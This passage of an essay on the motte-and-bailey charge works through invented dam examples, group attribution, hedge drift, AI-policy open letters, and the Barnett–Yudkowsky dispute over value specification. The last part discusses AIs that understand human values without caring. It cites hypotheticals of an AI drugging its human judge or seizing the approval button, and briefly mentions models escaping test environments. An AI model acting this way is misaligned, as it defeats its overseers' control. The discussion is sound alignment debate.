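Shackel can answer that charity helps a reader choose between meanings, but doesn't require the reader to switch meanings whenever that would help the author. If Foucault's "truth" refers to a set of procedures, it does so in the exciting sentences too, and his admirers have to give up what made them exciting. If it refers to truth, they have to deal with the implication that the sun revolved around the earth. Shackel worked through both readings rather than just picking the sillier one. This is a good answer about the passages he quotes, but it doesn't justify a verdict on everyone called a postmodernist.

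In an example from Jamal's post, a speaker says that trans women are not women, is told that this is bigoted, and replies that he was only saying that biological sex cannot be changed and that women's rights need protection. Jamal meant this as a retreat. Some commenters thought that the speaker had only reworded his first remark, and that the person who called him bigoted was at fault. Another suggested looking at the context in which people usually make the remark. The exchange offers little evidence for either reading, so the commenters mostly relied on what they already thought about such speakers.

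### When the charge is justified

Shackel, Alexander and Chappell do not give a full checklist. The following conditions are a synthesis of their accounts, with Harris's objection in mind. A critic is justified in charging an author with a motte-and-bailey if:

1. the author has advanced both the bold claim and the modest one;
2. when someone challenged the bold claim, the author defended the modest one as though that answered the challenge; and
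3. the author later went back to the bold claim without offering any new argument for it.

The critic should be able to quote the bold claim, or show that it follows from something the author wrote. The claim itself must also change, not just the reason for it. A commenter on Jamal's post described someone who says that gun restrictions are pointless because there are already too many guns. When shown cases where a restriction would have helped, he says that owning a gun is a right anyway. He has abandoned one argument for another, but his conclusion is as bold as before. Ruth does the same if she gives up the comparison between the dams and instead cites the seepage as evidence that the dam will fail.

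People ordinarily defend a conclusion by going back to premises that the other side accepts, so doing this is not in itself a retreat. Ruth can reasonably begin her answer to Daniel with the leak. She retreats if she also ends with the leak and acts as though she had defended her prediction.

Critics most often forget to check whether the author returned to the bold claim. Leaving an old essay on the newspaper's website is not a return, though reprinting it might be. An author can also return without repeating the bold claim, by making a demand that only the bold claim would justify, such as moving the town. Returning with an argument that is new to the critic is not a motte-and-bailey, even if the argument is weak or was written long ago. If Ruth goes back to predicting failure and cites a chapter she never mentioned to Daniel, she has given him something to answer. If the chapter is poor,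 he should criticize it as a bad argument.

In the radio interview imagined earlier, Ruth extended her estimate from fifty years to about eighty because of new drains. Daniel would not be justified in accusing her of a motte-and-bailey, because she gave a reason for moving from a bolder claim to a more modest one and so far has not gone back. But suppose that next spring she tells a residents' meeting that the dam will fail within fifty years, without mentioning the drains. When Daniel objects, she says her estimate is eighty, and a month later she tells the newspaper fifty again. Then the accusation would be justified, and he could prove it with four dated quotations.

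None of the conditions involves a motive. Shackel wrote about dishonest devices, but an author can also switch between two claims because she has never distinguished them. Daniel can describe what Ruth did without calling her a liar, and the description will be much easier to prove than an accusation of lying.

The diagnosis also establishes less than Shackel thought. He called it "invariably fatal", reasoning that a doctrine with this structure survives only because people keep moving between its two parts. But some people can defend a claim better than others. Ruth might retreat because she is bad at arguing on the radio, while an engineer in the next town could defend her prediction well. A justified charge shows only that she makes the bold claim more confidently than she can support.

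### Four innocent look-alikes

An author may be clarifying that she meant the modest claim from the start, after somebody took her to mean more. A good test, which Shackel used on Foucault, is to put the clarified meaning back into the original text and see whether the text still makes sense. Ruth's late explanation that "fail" only meant holding less water does not fit the essay if it also mentions a wave reaching the primary school. A genuine clarification has to fit the whole text, and the author has to accept it everywhere, including where the bolder meaning was more exciting.

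Shackel is arguably too quick to use *The Social Construction of Reality* as an example of a motte-and-bailey. Berger and Luckmann explain early in the book that they mean the construction of belief. The title overstates the book's claim, but they gave that explanation before any critic could object. To support the charge, Shackel would have to show that they later relied on the bolder meaning.

An author who openly retracts a claim retreats to a weaker one, as in a motte-and-bailey, but does not then return to the original. Suppose Ruth says that she was wrong to predict failure and now claims only that the leak is growing. If she keeps to this, she has lost an argument and admitted it, and critics who accuse her of a motte-and-bailey discourage authors from conceding anything. She may even return to the prediction later, if she has found better evidence and says what it is. But if she retracts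 only in an engineering journal, which the newspaper's readers will never see, she gets credit for honesty while keeping most of the benefit of the claim.

Sometimes an author holds both claims, but with different confidence. Ruth might be 95 per cent sure that the leak is growing and 20 per cent sure that the dam will fail. When Daniel presses her, she will be firm about the leak and tentative about the failure, which can look like a retreat. But if the dam can fail only if the leak is growing, it would be irrational for her to be more confident of the failure than of the leak. Most serious theories combine well-supported claims with more speculative ones. Daniel should check whether her confidence changes with her audience. If she tells engineers that the chance of failure is one in five but tells newspaper readers that the dam will fail, he can fairly criticise her.

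The remaining case that can look like a motte-and-bailey is a narrow step in a larger argument. Suppose Ruth publishes a paper showing only that her gauges were accurate. Daniel objects that accurate gauges don't make a dam fall down. She replies that she never said they did, and that the paper supports one premise of a case whose other premises she defends elsewhere. She hasn't retreated to a smaller claim, though Daniel may feel she has, because that claim is the only one she made in the paper.

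A single step should move readers by about as much as it supports the conclusion. Ruth's three premises earlier gave a 0.504 probability of failure. If the gauge paper makes the leak certain, that rises only to 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Proving that nobody will repair the dam would raise it further, to 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72, because that premise was the most doubtful.

Ruth can defend a narrow paper by listing the other premises and saying where she argues for them. She loses that defence if the paper concludes that the dam will fail, because she is then asking readers to accept the whole argument on the basis of one premise. Daniel can't refute the gauge readings by complaining that they leave out the repairs.

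## When different people hold the modest and the ambitious claim

Daniel could prove his charge with four dated quotations only because all four were Ruth's. Often the bold claim and the modest one come from different people on the same side. One member of Ruth's society asks the council for an inspection, and another tells the newspaper that everyone must leave the valley. Neither member has retreated from a claim, but Daniel may still feel that the society is unfairly escaping criticism.

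### Combining the views of different people

Daniel may be tempted to attribute to the whole society a conclusion drawn from premises that different members hold. De Morgan warned against this in 1847, and Walton treats it as a subtle kind of straw man. In the earlier example nobody held both premises, but a critic can make the same mistake even when most members accept each premise.

Suppose the society has 100 members. Fifty-five believe that any dangerous dam must come down, and 55 believe that this dam is dangerous. Daniel can truthfully report that a majority holds each view, but as few as 55 + 55 − 100 = 10 members may hold both, and only those who hold both are committed to demolition. If shares *p* and *q* of a group accept two premises, the share that accepts both is at least *p* + *q* − 1. When two premises have 75 per cent support each, at least half the group accepts both. With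 a third premise at 75 per cent, the minimum share that accepts all three is a quarter. Before Daniel says what the society wants, he should find members who accept the whole argument.

A critic can also blame one opponent for what another said. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, calls this a collateral straw man and illustrates it with an invented exchange between three candidates in Egypt's 2012 presidential election. Shafiq wants the old regime's people to stay in power, Morsi wants an Islamic order, and Sabahy wants neither. When Sabahy says that a revolution need not end in an Islamic republic, Shafiq accuses him of contradicting his earlier claim that Egyptians crave an Islamic order, but it was Morsi who made that claim. An inattentive listener could easily miss the mistake, because Shafiq has reported the view accurately and a real opponent holds it.

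### Groups A, B and C

The LessWrong post *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes how the accusation looks to its target. In its example, a critic says that the site's approach to rationality means basing all your thinking on explicit calculations. A defender links to articles in which people from the site recommend using emotion and intuition too. The critic replies that those articles are just the motte. The defender can then do almost nothing, because the critic will count any further article as more of the motte.

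The post then supposes that three groups exist under one name:

- Group A consistently makes and defends a sensible claim.
- Group B consistently makes and defends a crazy claim.
- Group C makes the crazy claim, but defends the sensible one when challenged.

A member of group A can truthfully say that she has never believed the crazy claim, but the critic can produce real quotations from group C and will take her denial for another retreat to the modest claim. She could decline to answer for the others, but people seldom do. Scott Alexander explains why in a passage the post quotes. He would like others to judge him on his own beliefs, but if they think of him as a liberal, whatever discredits other liberals will discredit him too.

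The post acknowledges that groups sometimes deliberately have different people make the modest and the ambitious claims. The youth organisations of Finnish political parties, for example, often make more radical claims than the parties themselves. This is probably partly deliberate and partly because young people are more radical. Nobody can say how much is deliberate, which makes it easier for a party to deny responsibility. The post therefore allows critics to make the charge but advises them to be very cautious, because they may put themselves in a position where nothing could change their minds.

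Shackel took the opposite view in 2014. Because he regarded a motte-and-bailey as a doctrine, he thought that anyone who says they hold it is open to criticism, even if different people put forward its two parts. He particularly wanted to expose believers who advance the bailey while relying on others to defend the motte.

His argument works when people have adopted a doctrine. If Ruth's society has a manifesto saying that the dam will fail and the valley must be evacuated, a member who signed it has accepted both claims, even if she talks only about inspections. But if the members have just joined a society for people who worry about dams, they have not all adopted anything so specific. Critics who attribute the boldest member's claim to all of them are relying on shared membership alone, which is the mistake De Morgan's critics made.

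### When a moderate shares the blame

Suppose Martha, the society's treasurer, tells the council that the dam needs an inspection. Other members distribute a flyer telling residents to evacuate, and frightened residents send donations. If Martha has never seen the flyer, Daniel has no complaint against her. If she knows about it, spends the donations, and tells anyone who objects that she has only asked for an inspection, she is profiting from a claim she won't defend. The charge would then be fair, even though Martha has never made the bold claim herself.

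Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested ways to tell these cases apart. One commenter would expect a sincere moderate, when challenged, to admit that other members are saying crazy things, and would be suspicious of a moderate who benefits too much from them. Another proposed asking the moderate to say so on the group's own channel. There are good grounds to suspect someone who rejects the claim in private, refuses to reject it publicly, and then shares the next post that repeats it.

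This test also gives the critic a way to change his mind. Suppose Daniel thinks it equally likely that Martha is a sincere moderate and that she is providing cover. Her moderate speeches don't help him decide, since she would make them in either case. He asks her to print a correction of the flyer in the society's newsletter. If a sincere moderate would agree 80 per cent of the time and someone providing cover only 10 per cent, her agreement raises the probability that she is sincere from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. A refusal lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18. The request tests her sincerity only if Daniel would count a correction as evidence rather than dismiss it as more of the motte.

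In the invented example, Martha could have innocent reasons for refusing. She may be unsure whether evacuation is necessary, or fear splitting a small society. Nobody has to publicly deny everything their allies say, which would take up most of a moderate's time if she had many reckless allies. Martha is more responsible the more she gains from the flyer and the more easily she could correct it.

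### Hedge drift

A bold claim can also arise from a modest one without anybody retreating. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes at length from an essay about this process, which the essay's author calls hedge drift. A researcher publishes a claim with caveats, which make it easier to defend but less striking. Journalists and other researchers leave out some of the caveats, until people are repeating something the researcher never said. For example, Abraham Maslow's 1943 paper presented his hierarchy of human needs as a tentative theory and discussed exceptions, but most people know it as a pyramid.

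Ruth's claim could change like this within a week. She writes in her book that the dam will probably fail within fifty years unless the council seals its core. A reporter writes that it will fail within fifty years, and a neighbour tells his children that it is going to burst. The children hear a much stronger claim than Ruth made, although nobody meant to deceive them.

Fast-growing movements are especially prone to this. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* gives the example of effective altruism, whose leaders, in its view, mostly recommend a healthy balance between helping others and living one's own life. But in a growing movement, most of the people you hear from are still working out what they think, and some of them write that living on more than $20,000 a year is basically murder. Outsiders would hear many such claims even if the leaders were always careful about what they said.

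According to the essay on hedge drift, some authors may want their qualifications to disappear as other people repeat their claims. They can defend the modest claim (the motte) while others spread the ambitious one (the bailey). This is safer than switching between the two claims themselves because it leaves no contradictory quotations. The essay also argues that authors who don't want this to happen have a duty to act, because people ought to prevent something bad if they have strong reasons to expect it and could prevent it by fairly simple means. Authors have seen qualifications disappear often enough to expect this.

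How much Ruth has to do depends on what counts as simple. She can put "probably" and "unless the council seals its core" in the same sentence as "fifty years", so that anyone who quotes the sentence has to quote them too. She can write to the newspaper when it gets her claim wrong, and she can correct her own society's flyer. She can't correct every neighbour who misstates it. But if she mentions the condition once in a footnote and leaves it out of all her talks, followers who omit it are repeating her accurately, and she is to blame for its loss.

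Daniel should also distinguish between the versions. He may refute the flyer, since people have read it, but he should not attribute its claim to Ruth.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Public statements about AI are prone to both problems because they are short and many people sign them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is only thirty-odd words long. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and under control and there is also "strong public buy-in". According to a note above the statement, the aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

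The signatories had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised an earlier statement on extinction risk, said the more than 50,000 signatories included five Nobel laureates and were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

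Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected on Twitter. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes him saying that everyone knew the statement was a prelude to global governance institutions with an "exclusive monopoly over the technology". There was no consensus for that, he wrote, so the statement created a false appearance of consensus for a radical and dangerous policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports more of his reasoning. Put together, it comes to roughly this:

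1. Unless countries coordinate, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible.
2. So a prohibition would work only if some global body enforced it.
3. The prohibition is meant to last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, and it is hard to see how the research needed to reach that agreement could go on under it.
4. So in practice the policy leads to a global body that controls the technology.
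5. Most of the signatories have not agreed to such a body, but people will cite their signatures in support of it.

Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, was surprised. He imagined the drafters had added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

Other defenders attacked the middle steps. One pointed out that governments ban unsafe technologies without creating a centralised power to own them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people can work out specific plans once they know others share their concern. He also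 asked why even the global body Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

If Ball is accusing the signatories of hiding their real aim, he needs evidence about particular people, and his own observation that they don't agree on global institutions makes a shared secret plan unlikely. If he means that a prohibition would require such institutions, he may be right, but that premise is his and not theirs. He can argue that they have overlooked a consequence of their position, but he shouldn't report it as what they want. Doing so resembles De Morgan's fallacy, except that the critic supplies the second premise himself.

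The critic has a stronger case if he is predicting how the statement will be used. An official could, without anyone being dishonest, cite its list of famous names in support of a treaty that half of them would hate. The organisers wanted the names to carry weight, and they can't control who uses them. But any agreement about an aim can be misused this way. If that were a reason not to publish one, nobody could have called for an end to child labour without drafting the law first.

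*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* accepts that worries like Ball's are reasonable and says it has no specific solution. It mainly suggests that people with a larger aim say so. It says MIRI has mostly done this, for example by openly saying that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, but that other groups have not always been as clear. It asks people who promote simple statements to watch for the problem and work against it. It also asks those who agree with a statement but distrust where it may lead to give these promoters some slack, though "not infinite slack".

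Each further aim the organisers announce will put off some potential signatories. That is Ball's point, because anyone who would have left on hearing the larger aim never supported it. But the advice applies only to people who have a larger aim. A signatory who wants the prohibition and has no view about how to enforce it can honestly say just that.

Some of the criticism was much weaker than Ball's. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although the note above it begins by saying that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Mowshowitz complains of similar treatment after the institute's letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He declined to sign that letter, and says people have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if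 they had all wanted the pause, when most of them had not. If he is right, this is a large-scale example of Lewiński's collateral straw man.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter of their own. They wrote that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need the option to buy time. They asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, also signed.

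Critics soon made much the same charge that Ball had made nine months earlier. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that the policy analyst Adam Thierer read the letter as a call for a global AI gatekeeper, and said that surrendering to a global pacing body would leave America more vulnerable without constraining China. Others thought the companies wanted regulation that would keep competitors out. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) answered that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. That is a fair reply to the charge of ulterior motives, but it doesn't answer Thierer, because a sincere person can also support something that leads to a gatekeeper.

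The letter mentions no gatekeeper and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. But tools for pacing every leading company would be useless unless somebody decided when to use them, and the letter doesn't say who. Thierer can reasonably press the signatories on this, and the letter's wording gives him some support. Fortune (2026) found it "notably careful and slightly vague". Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought the letter far too mild, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of AI models escaping their test environments, while the signatories had in mind AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was right, since fewer people would have signed a plainer letter.

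Deliberate ambiguity is a good reason to ask signatories what they mean, and many had already explained. Ball wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who goes by viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Thierer could therefore fairly ask Carroll, but not viemccoy, to defend a ban.

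Ball was not necessarily inconsistent in signing, either. In 2025 he objected to a prohibition that would last until scientists agreed on safety, and this letter contains no prohibition. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Ball explained his position in August: he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Ball had therefore told readers what larger aim he did and did not have, as *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* had asked people in his position to do.

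Within days, accounts of the letter's request had begun to change. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it as a request for an international framework "capable of throttling AI development". In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", and demanded that the companies pause at once. "Pause button" is a loose but recognisable description of a tool for buying time. The demand for an immediate pause was Sanders's own, based on recent accidents and the companies' earlier promises to stop if they lost control. But a reader could easily think that the scientists had asked for a pause now, and Mowshowitz pointed out that they had not.

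In September, the state lawmakers who led the writing of three laws on frontier AI went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They made this demand in their own names, so a critic who thinks it reckless should direct that criticism at them. The employees who signed in July would share responsibility for it only if they had agreed to it, or if they knowingly used the pressure it created while telling their critics that they had asked only for tools.

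## The quarrel over "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

Since language models became good at conversation, critics of MIRI have often cited "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, as a failed prediction. Yudkowsky says they have misread it. Matthew Barnett, the critic who once asked effective altruists for their most representative argument about AI risk, also thinks these critics are wrong, but he has a different criticism, which he says MIRI has misread.

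### A wish in a burning building

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their mother is inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Someone who sets it to heads and tosses a coin will see heads. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of causing a reset. If heads causes one 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general, if an outcome x ordinarily has probability P(x) and causes a reset with probability r(x), its new probability is proportional to:

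P(x) × (1 − r(x))

The Pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English. The user shows it a photograph of their mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

Here is how this could happen, using invented figures. Suppose firefighters ordinarily have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her to the pavement, and an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her over the rooftops. Because the explosion takes her farther, the Pump keeps that future once in a thousand times, but keeps the rescue only once in a million. The rescue gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001 and the explosion 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, so the explosion is now ten times as likely as the rescue.

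If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. The Pump also has a regret button and is set to avoid any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A powerful enough device can reach a goal in far more ways than its user can imagine.
2. Any short description of the goal leaves out things the user values, such as their mother's health or the life of the family dog.
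3. Some ways of satisfying the description sacrifice what it leaves out.
4. So no wish is safe if it is smaller than "an entire human morality".

He grants that some finite description would cover every judgment a person would make, but says it could be very long. A safe genie would have to share the values behind the wish, and then nobody would need to make the wish.

The argument requires the device to be powerful, but doesn't require it to be stupid. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how hard it would be to get a whole morality into a machine, although he calls it futile to write out wishes clause by clause, as the Open-Source Wish Project was trying to do. He also doesn't say that the Pump stands for an AI, but he mentions genies of higher intelligence, and readers connected the argument to AI. One commenter wrote that the lessons about genies were of course "supposed to be applied to artificial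 intelligences".

### The popular criticism

Critics usually compare the Pump with a chatbot. As Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, summarises their case, in what he admits is a caricature, it runs:

1. The genie in the essay does silly things because it lacks common sense.
2. So Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to get an AI to understand what people want.
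3. Language models turned out to understand this fairly easily.
4. So he should now expect alignment to be easier.

A commenter called cubefox, arguing with Yudkowsky under the essay, made the different point that models trained to follow instructions largely do what people want as well as understand it, at least when the task is to produce text. On this view, even early ones such as OpenAI's InstructGPT were fairly safe genies. cubefox allowed for exceptions, such as a model that writes a rhyming poem when asked for one without rhymes.

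### Understanding, specifying and caring

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought the problem was getting an AI to understand human values. He thought MIRI had expected trouble with specifying them, which is different from getting an AI to understand or care about them.

Suppose a house catches fire. A burglar who has watched it for a month may understand exactly which things the owner would miss most, but he has no reason to tell anyone. An inventory in her desk specifies those things in a form anyone can read, but someone still has to carry them out. Her sister cares about them and goes back for the photograph album.

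An AI could likewise understand human values and lie about them or say nothing. To specify those values, people need a function they can read and use, which takes an outcome and returns how good it is. MIRI called finding such a function the value identification problem. An AI cares about the values only if it uses them to choose its actions.

Barnett argues as follows:

1. MIRI's writers expected both specifying and caring to be hard.
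2. When people ask GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, about outcomes, it tells good ones from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and they can read its answers.
3. Later models will do this better, and for more than text.
4. So people will soon have an adequate specification, where "adequate" means about as good as a human's judgment.
5. So specifying values is easier than MIRI expected, and MIRI should think alignment somewhat easier too.

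His idea, as he later explained it, was that if one system can state what is good, programmers no longer have to get an AI to care about something as complicated as human morality. They only have to get the AI to care about that system's verdicts, which they can point to in a line of code. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

### What MIRI had written

Barnett's first premise is a claim about MIRI's own texts, and a 2017 talk by Nate Soares supports it best. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then said that most of the critical work lay in designing a process by which an AI would learn values, and in connecting the part of the AI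 that picks the highest-scoring action to what it had learned. This is nearly Barnett's division between specifying and caring, and Soares considered both unfinished. A year earlier he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Barnett also cites Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. Its page on value identification calls the complexity of human values a central difficulty. Another page says that building a nice AI is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

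A third Arbital page helps Barnett less. It describes a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value "in all its glory". According to the page, as of 2017 nobody had proposed one that survived criticism, so its author did regard specification as unsolved. But GPT-4 judges a few sentences of English, not the position of every atom. Barnett replies that such a high standard would be unreasonable. In the 2007 essay, a wish has to capture the judgments "you would make", which an ordinary person presumably already has. Yudkowsky has also written elsewhere that by the difficulty of alignment he means the difficulty of getting an AI that won't kill everyone, not one with perfect values.

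Yudkowsky's 2016 talk adds little. He asks why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then tells a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function (a formula for scoring outcomes), with disastrous results. Barnett mostly paraphrases the talk, calls the paraphrase his "best interpretation", and refers sceptics to the transcript. Yudkowsky could have told the fable while thinking that some other part of the problem was much harder.

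MIRI's 2017 technical agenda partly supports both sides. It says that an AI smart enough to work out its intended goals would still have to be built to pursue them, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraception. MIRI was therefore distinguishing between understanding a goal and caring about it years before GPT-4. The agenda also calls it implausible, perhaps impossible, to write out people's full intentions for a machine "even for simple tasks", which is Barnett's point. But it then suggests that AIs could learn values from data, as programs learn to recognise cats, which nobody can define in code. GPT-4 learned from data, so its success is what one would hope for from this proposal. That success conflicts with the agenda only if MIRI expected the learning to go badly, and the passages Barnett quotes don't say how hard it would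 be.

The last text is Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Barnett correctly points out that Bensinger's genie follows its formula exactly and doesn't care what the programmers meant by the formula, though the title might suggest an AI that understands its instructions and disobeys them. Bensinger worries that programmers must write an AI's first goals before it is clever enough to help, and that it will still act on their mistakes after it has become clever enough to see them.

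Bensinger also insists that a superintelligence would understand its makers perfectly well. He presented his essay as a follow-up to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", so at least one person on MIRI's side read Yudkowsky's parable this way long before anyone tested it on a chatbot.

### MIRI's first replies

In the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He added that if Barnett thought he had shown otherwise by "clever textual close reading", Barnett should start again.

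Barnett answered that he had never said this, and quoted two passages where he had denied it. He has since made his post clearer, and it now opens with another denial, so MIRI's people were answering a less careful version. But he says the earlier version already explained that he meant explicit specification, not passive understanding. Yudkowsky phrased his complaint as a conditional, but it would still have misled anyone who had not read the post.

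Yudkowsky's next point was more relevant. He wrote that the complexity of wishes makes it harder and more dangerous to get the right thing into an AI's preferences than if the right thing were very simple. He said that MIRI never means getting it into the AI's predictions. His distinction covers only what an AI predicts and what it prefers, but Barnett was asking about a function that people could read and use, which might be neither.

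A commenter guessed that Yudkowsky thinks human values are too small a target to hit by chance, while Barnett thinks programmers can now describe the target very briefly, as "ask GPT what's good". Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A defender of MIRI's view replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody believes telephones have made alignment easier.

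This is a good objection, but a language model, unlike a stranger on the telephone, can judge millions of answers while developers are training another model, and some developers already train models on such judgments. The objection then depends on whether a model trained this way would care about good outcomes or only about pleasing its judge, which is the part of the problem Barnett had left open.

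Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky had expected AIs to grasp human concepts only after becoming superintelligent, or very slightly before. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised somebody's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and said he should try to remember it. Bensinger has admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would handle language so well so early, and said they had updated some of their models of AI as a result.

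Someone, apparently Bensinger, replied to the commenter, doubting that the Yudkowsky of 2008 would have thought early language ability solved a major part of the problem and asking for concrete ways it would help. The commenter suggested making AI systems think out loud in text that people can read.

### The note of May 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He said the example was not literally about an AI, and that he would have used an AI example if his subject had been what AIs can't do. The essay was about how complex human values are. That complexity mattered to a larger argument because it affected how much people would have to get an AI to want.

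The note came more than sixteen years after the essay, during a dispute, but other evidence supports its account. The account fits the essay, in which Yudkowsky discusses how long a description of human judgments would be and asks for a genie that shares those judgments. Bensinger's follow-up, published eleven years before the note, also supports the account.

Yudkowsky's remark that the Pump in his example is not an AI proves less. Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes has no people in it, but readers are right to apply it to people. Yudkowsky denied only that the Pump *is* an AI, and in the same note he applied the lesson to superintelligence. A reviewer of Barnett's post misread the note as an implausible denial that the essay is a parable about AI, and claimed the right to read the essay as one whatever its author said in 2024.

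He gave a fuller explanation that year in his answer to cubefox. Suppose, Yudkowsky wrote, that human values take 13,333 bits to describe, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. The essay says that all these bits have to get into whatever steers the system. It doesn't say that this is difficult, and for all he had argued there, people might do it by typing in 13,333 answers. A language model that predicts what a person would say about a burning building has the bits in its beliefs, which doesn't put them into its preferences. (He refers throughout to a grandmother, so even authors can misremember their examples.)

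cubefox objected that instruction-following models do more than predict what people want. Barnett agreed, and asked Yudkowsky at what level of ability he expected AIs to begin misinterpreting wishes. Would it count against him if a model could work for months at the level of a very capable person, carry out instructions as people meant them, and let its makers switch it off? Barnett thought Yudkowsky could reasonably say that he had only ever meant systems far beyond GPT-4, but wanted him to say where the trouble would start.

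### The exchange with Barnett

Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was about him, but he replied to it under the essay in October 2024. He repeated that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AIs to misunderstand people, and restated his argument about a readable function.

Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about the complexity of what has to go into the AI. Even a perfect black box for judging outcomes would not change that complexity, and nobody knows how to point an AI at anything, including a black box. The box also has to exist in the physical world. If the box is a person who presses a button, drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button may work just as well for the AI.

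Barnett said he was making a narrow point about outer alignment (giving an AI the right objective), and that Yudkowsky was answering with the difficulty of inner alignment (getting the AI to pursue that objective). He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky that people could keep control of the button, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. As for the essay, he was responding to what Yudkowsky had "clearly and explicitly written", and did not think it mattered much what Yudkowsky had intended in 2007.

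Yudkowsky called this anachronistic. Somebody else had coined the terms years after the essay, and he didn't accept the division behind them. He said his point was that "crisp physical predicates", such as distance from a building, can't express what people want. Barnett replied that he had used the later term only as a description.

Barnett did no harm by using the later terms, since he didn't attribute them to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's objection to the division itself is more serious, because splitting a problem in two may make half of it look solved when the halves only make sense together. But Soares drew much the same division in a 2017 talk on MIRI's behalf. Yudkowsky doesn't have to agree with what a colleague said, though Barnett could fairly use the talk to discuss MIRI's position. A point about what people can't express with simple physical descriptions is also a point about specification,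 whatever it is called.

A third commenter then pointed out that Barnett was disputing the larger argument MIRI was making around 2016 and 2017, not the essay, which his post cited only twice, for minor purposes. Barnett confirmed this. He said the essay was a parable without a clear thesis, so it could hardly be wrong in a strict sense.

The commenter slightly simplifies Barnett's position. Earlier in the same exchange, Barnett had written that outer alignment seemed easier than Yudkowsky "portrayed it to be in this post, and elsewhere", and he later called the essay's portrayal misleading. If he thought the essay misled people about how hard specification is, he was criticising it as well as the later argument. Yudkowsky was therefore reasonable to demand that Barnett keep the two separate, even though Barnett's post had mostly done so.

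Yudkowsky and Barnett each wanted the other to judge a narrow claim without bringing in the rest of alignment, but each answered the other's claim with a broader one. Yudkowsky's narrow claim was the essay's point about complexity, and Barnett's was his point about specification.

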